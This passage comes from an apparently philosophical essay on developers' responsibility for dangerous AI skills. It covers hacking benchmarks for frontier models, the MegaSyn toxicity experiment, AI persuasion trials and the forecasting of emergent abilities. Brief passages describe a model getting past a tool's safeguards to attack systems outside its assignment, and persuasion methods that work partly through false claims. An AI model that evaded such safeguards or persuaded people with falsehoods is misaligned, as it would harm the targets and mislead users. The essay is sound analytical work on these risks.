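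The rival's decision may also depend on the laboratory's. Michael Smithson, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid, distinguishes a trade-off, in which one person weighs benefits against risks, from a *social dilemma*, in which each person's choice changes the results for everyone. His example is two countries deciding whether to destroy their smallpox stocks. His framework also suits two laboratories deciding whether to release a dangerous skill. In the table, 4 is a laboratory's best result and 1 its worst, and the first number in each pair is our laboratory's.

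| | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Laboratory withholds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Laboratory releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory does better by releasing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither release. Once both have released, each can truthfully say that the other would have supplied the skill anyway. If that excused them, neither would have to answer for a result they produced together.

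Smithson separates two motives that push people towards the bad result. Greed is the hope of gaining an advantage while the other side holds back, and fear is the worry of being the only one to hold back. The replacement defence seems to rest on fear. We can test this by asking whether the laboratory would still release the model if it were sure that its rival would not. If so, the rival's behaviour isn't its reason. If not, it has good reason to seek an agreement with the rival, and its defence is weaker if it has never tried.

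The laboratory is still accountable even when the defence succeeds as an argument about consequences. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* starts from the common intuition that a person shares responsibility for a bad outcome if and only if she was involved in bringing it about and could have avoided being involved. The laboratory could have avoided being involved in the victim's death, even though the death itself may have been unavoidable. McMahan's example of the man whom a murderer was about to kill supports the same conclusion, because the man still seems to have had a right that nobody else kill him first.

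### Responsibility across a network

One company may train a general model, a second may build a tool around it, and a customer may use the tool against a target. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) offers a theory of responsibility for outcomes that many people produce together.

Floridi begins with a point that a defender of double effect could accept. If Alice means to cause one thing, and that thing causes another, it doesn't follow that she means to cause the second. He uses this point to argue that when many harmless acts add up to a serious harm that nobody intended, nobody is responsible under an ethics that considers only intentional acts. He proposes to start instead from whether the people or surroundings affected are better or worse off. He then traces responsibility back through the network, much as errors pass backwards through a neural network during training, and by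 default holds everyone who causally contributed fully responsible. He aims more to encourage groups to prevent harm than to punish individuals.

The theory fits the poisoner poorly, because it concerns harms that arise from morally neutral acts and his act is wicked. Floridi thinks that outcomes which reduce to individual good and bad acts raise no special conceptual problem. His account better suits the laboratory's supply chain, where one person chose the texts, another wrote exercises and a third rented out the computers. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* also describes "moral enablers", which are neutral in themselves but can make both good and bad behaviour easier. A general model could reasonably count as one.

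*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* applies Floridi's theory to people who build AI tools for breaking into computer networks. Companies use these tools to find weaknesses in their own networks. The user ordinarily bears the primary responsibility for harm, but on Floridi's account researchers and the tool's developers may also be fully responsible. Happe, Cito and Wachter ask whether a toolmaker could reasonably have foreseen the harm and had enough power to prevent it, since blame ordinarily requires both.

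They imagine a toolmaker who installs the best available safeguards to keep an agent from attacking systems outside its assignment. Later, the user replaces the language model inside the tool, or the model's provider upgrades it. The rest of the tool is unchanged, but the new model can get past the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated when the toolmaker built the tool. They conclude that this weakens the case for blaming the toolmaker, though he still contributed causally and may keep some responsibilities from his role.

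That seems right about the toolmaker, but the same excuse would not automatically cover the provider, who chose to upgrade the model and was much better placed to test what the new version could do. And once one replacement model has got past the safeguards, a toolmaker who sells the same design again can hardly call the next failure unforeseeable. Happe, Cito and Wachter recommend that toolmakers publish an analysis of how people might later modify their tools, and that companies control access to models that are good at hacking and check who their customers are.

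## Whether the dangerous skills were by-products or aims

We can stipulate what an invented laboratory is aiming at, but to learn a real developer's aims, outsiders depend largely on what the company publishes. In early 2026, two companies gave quite different accounts of how a general model had become good at breaking into software.

### Two accounts of a hacking skill

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write *exploits* for them, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed. The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), says, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities."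 It calls the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and adds that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex two months earlier. It is mainly a programming model, though the company presents it as a step towards "a single, general-purpose agent" for technical work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities".

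These statements concern slightly different skills. OpenAI says it trained its model to find flaws, which anyone defending a system has to do first, but it does not say it trained the model to exploit them. Anthropic's denial covers both finding and exploiting flaws.

Outsiders cannot easily check either statement. Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with the model, describes the training only in general terms, as a mixture of public and private data and text from other models, followed by substantial post-training. If some of the programming exercises required the model to repair security flaws, Anthropic could truthfully say that it had not "explicitly" trained the model to attack anything, although those exercises would have taught it much of what an attacker needs. Still, the account is believable, because a model that gets better at following what a long program does,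 and at trying one approach after another until something works, should also get better at making that program misbehave.

### What the tests found

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI compared GPT-5.3-Codex with the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex. The figures below for Mythos Preview come from Carlini and colleagues, the model's system card, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Those for GPT-5.3-Codex come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which includes tests by the security company Irregular.

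| Test | New model | Earlier model |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Mythos Preview** | | |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 181 | 2 |
| ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known flaws | 157 | 15 |
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws from a description | 83% | 67% |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | | |
| Attacks on 15 simulated networks | 12 | 8 |
| CVE-Bench: finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 90% | 87% |
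| Irregular's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges | 72% | 75% |

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and Anthropic left out the browser's outer layer of protection. Nearly every successful attempt by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, although it still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two from the test.

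Independent testing by the AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI models for the British government, also found a large improvement. According to the Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. A month later, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts.

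Comparing the two models with each other is harder, because their developers mostly used different tests. An exception is CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out an attack with several stages. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) confirmed with Irregular, which built the test, that different companies' scores on it are comparable. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of its runs, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. Mythos Preview, whose skill was a by-product, was therefore much better at carrying out attacks, at least on this test.

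The effect of OpenAI's direct training is also hard to see in its results. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it trained to find flaws, then GPT-5.2-Codex presumably reached 87 per cent on CVE-Bench without such training. The newer model scored three points lower on Irregular's vulnerability challenges, but Irregular ran the older one with different supporting software, so the gap means little. The clearest gain was on the simulated networks, and OpenAI attributes much of it to the model's ability to keep a long operation on course. That ability is closer to the "autonomy" in Anthropic's account than to skill at finding flaws.

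The direct training may still have had an effect. Epoch AI points out that no public test of finding flaws in source code leaves models much room to score higher, and that skill may be what the training improved.

### What the difference in aim changes

If criminals got hold of both models and did about the same damage with each, the victims would have no reason to care which company had planned for the skill. The second condition of double effect doesn't distinguish between the companies either, because neither plan depends on anyone breaking into anything. If the aim matters, it must be for some other reason.

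As with the invented laboratories, it affects which excuses are available. Only Anthropic might plead surprise, at least at the size of the improvement.

Whether the dangerous skills were by-products or aims also affects what each company could have done instead. OpenAI could have left out the vulnerability training, though the model would then have been less useful to programmers checking their own work. Anthropic had no such training to leave out, so it would have had to give up some of the improvement in programming and reasoning, or try to remove the dangerous skills later. This seems to make OpenAI's choice harder to defend, but only if leaving out the training would have made the model much less dangerous. Judging by the scores of GPT-5.2-Codex, it might not have.

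Training for a skill on purpose can even count in a developer's favour, because the developer chooses what to reward and can reward the part that defenders need. OpenAI trained its model to help with security work that could help attackers or defenders, but to refuse or redirect requests for things like malware or stolen passwords. A developer doesn't choose the form of a by-product, and has to find out afterwards what the model can do. In these two cases, the skill that a company chose to train, finding flaws, is less dangerous than the one that arose as a by-product.

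"We didn't train for it" is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds. It may show that a company had no simple way to avoid the skill, but it also means that nobody designed the skill with safety in mind, so the company has all the more reason to test the finished model thoroughly before anyone else uses it. Uniacke's duty to prevent harm that one has enabled applies equally to both companies.

### How narrowly can a developer describe its aim?

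OpenAI mentions finding flaws but not exploiting them. If a company can narrow its stated aim like this, perhaps it can keep narrowing it until every harm counts as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

Philippa Foot gave the best-known example in her 1967 article *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Cave explorers are following a fat man out of a cave when he gets stuck in the entrance. Floodwater is rising behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they intend only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death is an unfortunate side effect. They would be delighted if he survived, and their escape would succeed just as well, so Duff's test seems to support them. Foot thought this was plainly a misuse of double effect, because the man's death is too close to what the explorers mean to do to him for them to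 call it unintended.

In 2006 William FitzPatrick, whose reply to Thomson came up earlier, proposed a way to tell when a harm is too close to an intended act to count as merely foreseen. He distinguishes between an act that merely *causes* a harm and one that *constitutes* it. Given what human bodies are like, blowing a man to pieces constitutes killing him, so the explorers cannot intend it without intending his death. The tactical bomber, by contrast, intends to destroy a factory, and the deaths of the people next door are a further effect of that destruction, even if they are just as certain.

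This solution differs from Quinn's, which depends on whether the agent means to involve the victim. It leaves some hard cases, because people can disagree about where one event ends and the next begins. But it raises a useful question about dangerous skills: does having the skill a developer aimed at already amount to having the dangerous one, or does the model need something more?

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

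Epoch AI distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it. Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a program could write data in the wrong part of a computer's memory, while exploiting it means working out exactly how to use that mistake to take control of the machine.

A model can be good at finding software flaws but bad at exploiting them. Anthropic reported 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. But when asked to turn Firefox flaws into exploits, the same model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. A developer that trained such a model to find flaws could fairly say it had not aimed to make the model able to exploit them. On FitzPatrick's account, this claim is very different from the explorers' excuse.

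The gap between finding flaws and writing exploits was wider in Opus 4.6 than in Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in writing exploits (plausibly three to thirteen), but finds it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Earlier models were already good at that. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

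Training can also teach the skills together. An automatic grader has to tell whether the model has found a real flaw, and an obvious way is to ask for proof. If a developer rewards its model only for making the faulty program crash, it is training the model to trigger flaws as well as notice them, whatever it says in its announcement. Cheng and colleagues explain that triggering a flaw falls short of a full exploit, which gives the attacker new powers over the machine. But sometimes a crash is all an attacker wants. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that would have let an outsider repeatedly crash machines from a distance. For a flaw like that, proving that it is real is nearly the same as carrying out an attack.

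A well-meaning developer might also train its model in the more dangerous skill of writing exploits to make it a more reliable flaw-finder. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it is so good at writing exploits, since a working exploit shows that the flaw exists. This saves defenders a lot of time. A developer with this aim would intend the skill as a means to better defence, much as the laboratory looking for antidotes intends a skill with toxic compounds.

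The companies treat finding flaws and developing exploits as different skills. Anthropic's monitoring classes the first as "dual use" and the second as "high risk dual use". The company cannot tell from either label what a particular customer wants. OpenAI notes, in describing its trusted access programme, that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might come from someone who wants to repair a program or someone who wants to attack it.

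FitzPatrick's distinction also limits the objection based on closeness. The skill of writing exploits does not consist in injuring anyone, since a security tester may use it on her employer's network with permission. Closeness makes it harder for a developer to deny aiming at the skill, but it does not show that the developer intends harm, as the terror bomber does.

### A drug-design tool that could look for poisons

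In one case from chemistry, the useful skill and the dangerous one were almost identical. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described it in 2022 in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used a program called MegaSyn to design possible medicines. MegaSyn was a specialised tool, not a general model.

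The program proposed new molecules, and other software predicted how each would behave in the body. Molecules scored higher if they looked likely to treat a disease and lower if they looked poisonous. The program then proposed more molecules like the ones that had scored well. The company used a toxicity predictor to keep poisonous molecules out of its medicines.

A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons then invited the company to speak at a conference about how new technology might be misused. To prepare, the researchers tried rewarding predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the program had produced about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. Predictions can be wrong, and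 designing a molecule is a long way from producing it, so the experiment did not show that the program could give someone a usable weapon.

MegaSyn's developers certainly intended the predictor to recognise poisons, since it would have been useless to them otherwise, but only so that they could avoid them. The same knowledge can be used to find poisons. A model that can find a flaw may still be unable to exploit it, whereas MegaSyn needed no further skill to search for poisons once someone changed its search target.

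On FitzPatrick's account, the developers intended a dangerous skill, even if nobody would have described it to them that way. Yet it would be absurd to think worse of them for wanting to keep their medicines safe. Any criticism they deserve is for not considering how someone might misuse the tool, and they made that criticism themselves when they admitted they had been naive. A general model trained to warn people about dangerous chemicals would raise a similar difficulty, because the better it became at recognising them, the more useful it could be to someone who wanted to cause harm.

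### How models learn to persuade

Persuasion allows a more direct comparison between by-products and aims, because researchers have measured both in the same experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and then rated it again. The researchers covered 707 political issues and measured each model's effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

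The researchers compared models whose initial training had used very different amounts of computation, to find out how much persuasiveness comes from scale alone. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 percentage points to the average change in opinion. When they gave a range of models identical training in conversation, so that only scale differed, the gain was similar, at 1.83 points. The larger models became somewhat more persuasive without anyone having to train them to win arguments, so this gain was a by-product.

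The researchers then tried to train for persuasion deliberately. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference. It worked much better to add a *reward model*, a second AI model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The first model wrote at least twelve replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. On freely downloadable models this added 2.32 points, more than a tenfold increase in scale did. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

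Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. That is an improvement of 27 per cent, while the best result from persuasion training was an improvement of 51 per cent.

The results for commercial models complicate the apparent finding that aiming at persuasion matters more than letting it emerge. The reward model added only about 0.63 points to models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already prepared for the public. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and apparently different only in their post-training, were 3.5 points apart. OpenAI's ordinary work on the model between August 2024 and March 2025 made more difference than a tenfold increase in scale or any of the researchers' deliberate methods.

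We do not know what OpenAI was aiming for in that work. It may have been trying to make the model clearer or better informed, and the model may have become more persuasive as a result. Or it may have rewarded answers that people liked, which are perhaps also the answers that convince them. An outsider who sees only that the model became more persuasive cannot tell whether anyone intended it.

Users usually write a model's instructions, including any instruction to use facts and evidence. A political campaign could take a general model whose developer had no interest in persuasion, tell it to argue with facts, and gain more persuasive power than it would by switching to a model ten times the size. The user would then be deliberately exploiting a skill that was a by-product of the developer's work. The same was true of MegaSyn once its developers, who were also its users, decided to reward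 toxicity.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. If a model persuades people by presenting a great many claims, and a good number of them are false, then the false claims are part of how it persuades. A company that trained the model to persuade might call them a side effect, but they seem closer to a means than to the civilian deaths in the tactical bomber case. The company need not have wanted any falsehoods and would be glad to get the same effect from true claims, but that is much like the explorers' wish that the fat man might survive the dynamite.

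### Persuading better than the experts

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial AI models with skilled human persuaders. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best before. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

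The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. The models outperformed ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and the best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament by 5.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. This did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

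The reason for the AI's advantage matters to whether the skill was an aim or a by-product. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The models won by producing a lot of relevant information very quickly, apparently not through any special talent for manipulation. A student wants the same thing from a model that explains chemistry. A developer who trains a model for knowledge and fluency, and makes it fast enough to be pleasant to use, has already done most of what it takes to build a very good persuader. The experiments covered only written conversation, so we can infer little from them about how the same models would do in a televised debate or on a doorstep.

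### Does aiming at everything include the dangerous parts?

A critic might say that looking for separate aims misunderstands how these companies work. They are trying to build a model that is good at everything, including dangerous skills, rather than one designed for burglary, poisoning or propaganda. On this argument, anyone who aims at general ability thereby aims at the dangerous skills it includes, so no skill of a general model is a by-product.

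There is some reason to think that developers of general models intend the dangerous skills too. Someone who sets out to paint a whole wall intends to paint the bottom left-hand corner, even if she never thinks about the corner, because painting it is part of painting the wall. OpenAI hopes for an agent that can work "across the full spectrum of real-world technical work". That work includes testing the security of computer networks, so a model that couldn't do it would fall short of the description.

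A model usually doesn't need dangerous skills to be general. One that could help with almost any task except making poisons would still be a general model. Its developer would not regard the missing skill as a gap to fill before release, and would probably advertise its absence. Companies that train their models to refuse requests for malware show that they do not want a product that does everything, although a refusal may leave the underlying skill in place.

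A better comparison is with a man who orders every dish on a menu because he can't be bothered to choose. He is allergic to nuts and knows that one of the dishes contains them. He ordered that dish and can't complain when it arrives, but he wasn't aiming to get it, and he would be pleased to hear that the kitchen had run out. A developer that trains on nearly all the text it can find, because sorting through it would be slow and expensive, has chosen the dangerous parts in the same way. This gives it a reason to keep them away from people they could hurt, but its responsibility is the kind that comes with a foreseen effect, not an intended one.

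The argument is stronger where the useful and dangerous abilities are the same. MegaSyn's developers could not have aimed at recognising poisons without aiming at the skill a poisoner would want. Similarly, a company cannot aim at quick, well-informed explanation without aiming at most of what made the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments persuasive. The overlap is only partial for exploits, as Opus 4.6's results show. The claim that generality includes its dangerous parts therefore has to be tested for each skill and is not true by definition.

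Companies sometimes advertise a dangerous skill. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex ends with a table that lists scores for cybersecurity challenges alongside those for office work and software engineering. The new model scored 77.6 per cent on the cybersecurity challenges, up from its predecessor's 67.4 per cent, and the skill looks like one of the product's achievements. In the system card, published the same day, OpenAI treats performance on such challenges as evidence of risk, and reports no material change in the model's best performance on the professional set. A company may reasonably see a skill both ways, but once it presents the skill to customers as an improvement, it can hardly describe it as an accident it would rather have avoided.

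A skill can also begin as a by-product and become an aim later. Even if nobody at Anthropic was trying to make a model that could write exploits, the company saw what Mythos Preview could do before offering it to anyone. It then gave selected partners access for defensive security work. The skill was now the reason for the offer, and by Duff's test the project would have failed if the model had been bad at security. Anthropic's statement about training may be accurate, but it describes the company's aims only until it discovered the skill. In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which completed 36.7 per cent of its runs on CyScenarioBench. By then the company knew that the skill was valuable to its partners, so it would need better evidence than the origin of the first model to show that it was not aiming at the same skill in the second.

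## How much developers could foresee

A developer can foresee some things about a dangerous skill and not others. The invented laboratory may foresee that its model will be able to do chemistry without knowing how well. It may have a good idea of how well, but not know whether the skill will come with this model or the next. Even if it knows all of that, it may be unsure whether anyone will die, because this also depends on what poisoners can buy and how competent they are.

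Whether "we could not have known" is a good excuse depends on which decision it is meant to cover. Before training, a company has only forecasts. Once the model exists, the company can test it, and after release it can see what people ask for. A company might therefore have a good excuse for training a model but not for releasing it.

### Certain harm and possible harm

Fuller statements of double effect give a morally certain harm more weight than a probable one, partly because expected harm rises with probability. In the calculation based on Douglas's procedure, a 5 per cent chance of 3,000 deaths counted as 150 deaths; if the deaths had been certain, all 3,000 would have counted.

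An agent who is certain of causing harm also has to accept more than one who only risks it. A tactical bomber who is certain that civilians will die has to decide that destroying the factory is worth their lives, while a laboratory that faces a 5 per cent chance of a poisoning has to decide only that the benefits are worth the risk. The laboratory can keep trying to reduce that risk, or withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble. Unlike the bomber, it can also sincerely hope that nobody will die.

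This second reason is harder to turn into a rule. Suppose one model is certain to lead to one death, and another has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a thousand deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same. If certainty deserved extra weight beyond that number, the second model would be easier to justify, and a developer could improve its moral position by replacing a small, certain harm with an unlikely catastrophe. It seems safer to discount a harm for being improbable only once, when calculating the expected harm.

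How certain a harm is also depends on how we describe it. The laboratory can be nearly sure that one of its 50 million users will poison someone, but not that any particular user will. Any harm becomes unlikely if we describe it in enough detail. The developer should therefore weigh the harm under the broadest description that is still specific enough for it to work out what precautions to take.

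### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, two groups of researchers argued that developers could predict much about a large language model but not what it could do.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, begins with *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. These formulas had been very reliable, but skill at a particular task could be harder to predict. OpenAI had built its GPT-3 model in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion was right 8 per cent of the time, and one with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time.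 The paper compares this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful skills might emerge in the same way as addition. They also said that even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities because nobody has yet entered the prompts that would reveal them.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collected dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two different contexts. Its developers suggested that the model's design or its training objective might be the problem. Google's PaLM, trained with much more computation, later passed the test without the redesign they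 had proposed. Anyone who relied on their explanation would have wrongly expected that more computation wouldn't help.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a model has probability *p* of getting each part of an answer right, and the answer has *L* parts, the probability of a perfect answer is about

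*p*<sup>*L*</sup>

This assumes that the parts are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they aren't, but the approximation matched the published curves well. Suppose five invented models, each ten percentage points better than the last at getting a single part right, are given problems with ten parts.

| Chance of getting one part right | Average parts right out of 10 | Chance of a perfect answer |
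|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A sixth model that got 98 per cent of the parts right would give a perfect answer 82 per cent of the time. A small test makes the effect worse, because with 100 problems each of the first two models would more likely than not score zero, and a researcher might conclude that they lacked the skill.

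The GPT-3 figures look less abrupt when we convert them to accuracy per digit. For a sum with a three-digit answer, 8 per cent accuracy corresponds to getting each digit right about 43 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent accuracy to about 93 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

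Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument that all-or-nothing scoring makes gains look sudden. On six of their tasks, they found that the probability models gave to correct answers was improving even in small models whose scores looked random. But they thought the scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on tasks where a model only had to choose between options. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later tested the scoring explanation on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using scores that give credit for near misses. Performance still began to improve only after the models' average prediction error fell below a certain level.

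More recent work partly supports both sides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, though only in small models. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, some of the remaining jumps depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Some training runs produce a model with the ability and others don't, so a developer might be able to estimate how often the ability appears without knowing whether its own model will have it.

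If a dangerous skill improves gradually, as Schaeffer and colleagues' account suggests, a developer that recorded only perfect answers could have seen it coming by giving partial credit, so the developer is partly at fault for being surprised. If the skill really does appear abruptly, the developer has a better excuse for getting the date wrong.

The danger can still rise suddenly even when partial credit rises gradually. A poisoner who gets nine steps out of ten right may have no poison, so the last column of the table matters most to him. A developer that tracks the middle column can see that the last column is about to rise, and so has reason to act while the model is still failing.

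### Forecasting a particular skill

Many specific skills don't improve predictably with scale, which makes it harder for developers to act early. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance jumped, went up and down, got worse with scale or showed no clear trend. A task could also be predictable in one study and erratic in another that used slightly different methods. Their work was not specifically about dangerous skills, and they acknowledge that better techniques might make forecasts more reliable.

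A year later, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) reported some progress in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Scaling laws held for models with as few as 4 million parameters, which take under an hour to train on a single chip, provided that researchers first tried enough training settings. They saw no law with 4 settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Small errors still grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger models, and the law predicts average error, not skill at chemistry.

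Their work also relies on an earlier finding that two models trained on the same data have the same skills if they reach the same average error, even when nobody could have named those skills beforehand. A developer that has tested one model can use this finding to predict what a differently designed one can do. The finding doesn't help the first developer to reach a new level of error, which is usually one of the companies that build the most capable models.

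*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper end of what models can do after post-training, rather than the score a typical model will get. That estimate is useful to a developer worried about misuse, because a determined user will try to get the best performance he can from the model.

Some forecasters ignore the details of training and extrapolate from dates. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first predicted how highly people would rate the best models by a given date, then used that rating to predict test scores. One test was Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 55 per cent of the puzzles with simple supporting software, and 66 per cent with the best available. They warned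 that their forecasts might be too low, because the method did not account for models that use extra computation to work through a problem.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench puzzle it attempted, in all ten trials of each. The comparison isn't quite fair to the forecasters, because Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 puzzles and announced the model three months after the forecast's target date. Still, a developer who read the forecast in early 2025 would have had about a year's warning that models would solve most of these puzzles, but would probably have underestimated how good they would become.

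### What developers expected of their own models

In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) listed "risks we foresee" from the model, including cybersecurity and the proliferation of weapons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company engaged more than 50 experts to help it understand the model and its risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes how teams of experts spent the months before release probing GPT-4, including for help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

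In chemistry, the testers also connected GPT-4 to other tools and had it search for compounds similar to ones they already knew. It could rework some harmful compounds publicly described online, but the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.

OpenAI therefore foresaw the kind of chemistry skill GPT-4 would have before releasing it, and had some evidence of how strong that skill was. It knew much less about the resulting harm, since a model's answers in a test don't show what someone could do with them in a laboratory. The evidence about strength was also limited. ARC, a separate group, had tested GPT-4 for signs that it could act dangerously on its own, but OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version.

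Almost any developer of a general model can foresee what kind of skill it will have. The skill's strength is harder to foresee, but it can become clearer during a project, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs in training pointed to a model with very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before staff could widely use an early version, which it had never done before. It made that version available internally on 24 February. Tests then showed how good the model was at breaking into software, so any surprise can excuse only what Anthropic did before those tests.

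Anthropic may also have had better warning than outsiders. On a single measure that combined many test scores, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where the company placed the change in the trend. Anyone extending the old trend would have expected a weaker model. But Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to particular advances by its own researchers, who presumably had some reason to expect a jump. We should therefore judge a developer by what its own staff could have worked out, not by what a well-informed outsider could have predicted from published trends.

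Before April 2025, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of them. A forecast of models' hacking skill could therefore have been badly wrong after only twelve months.

### A trial that surprised the forecasters in the other direction

The Cybench forecast was too low, but forecasts of what people could do with a model's help have been much too high. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial measured uplift directly by comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

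The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use ordinary websites and 77 to use the same websites plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, were switched off. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories use this virus routinely, and it isn't known to cause disease. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

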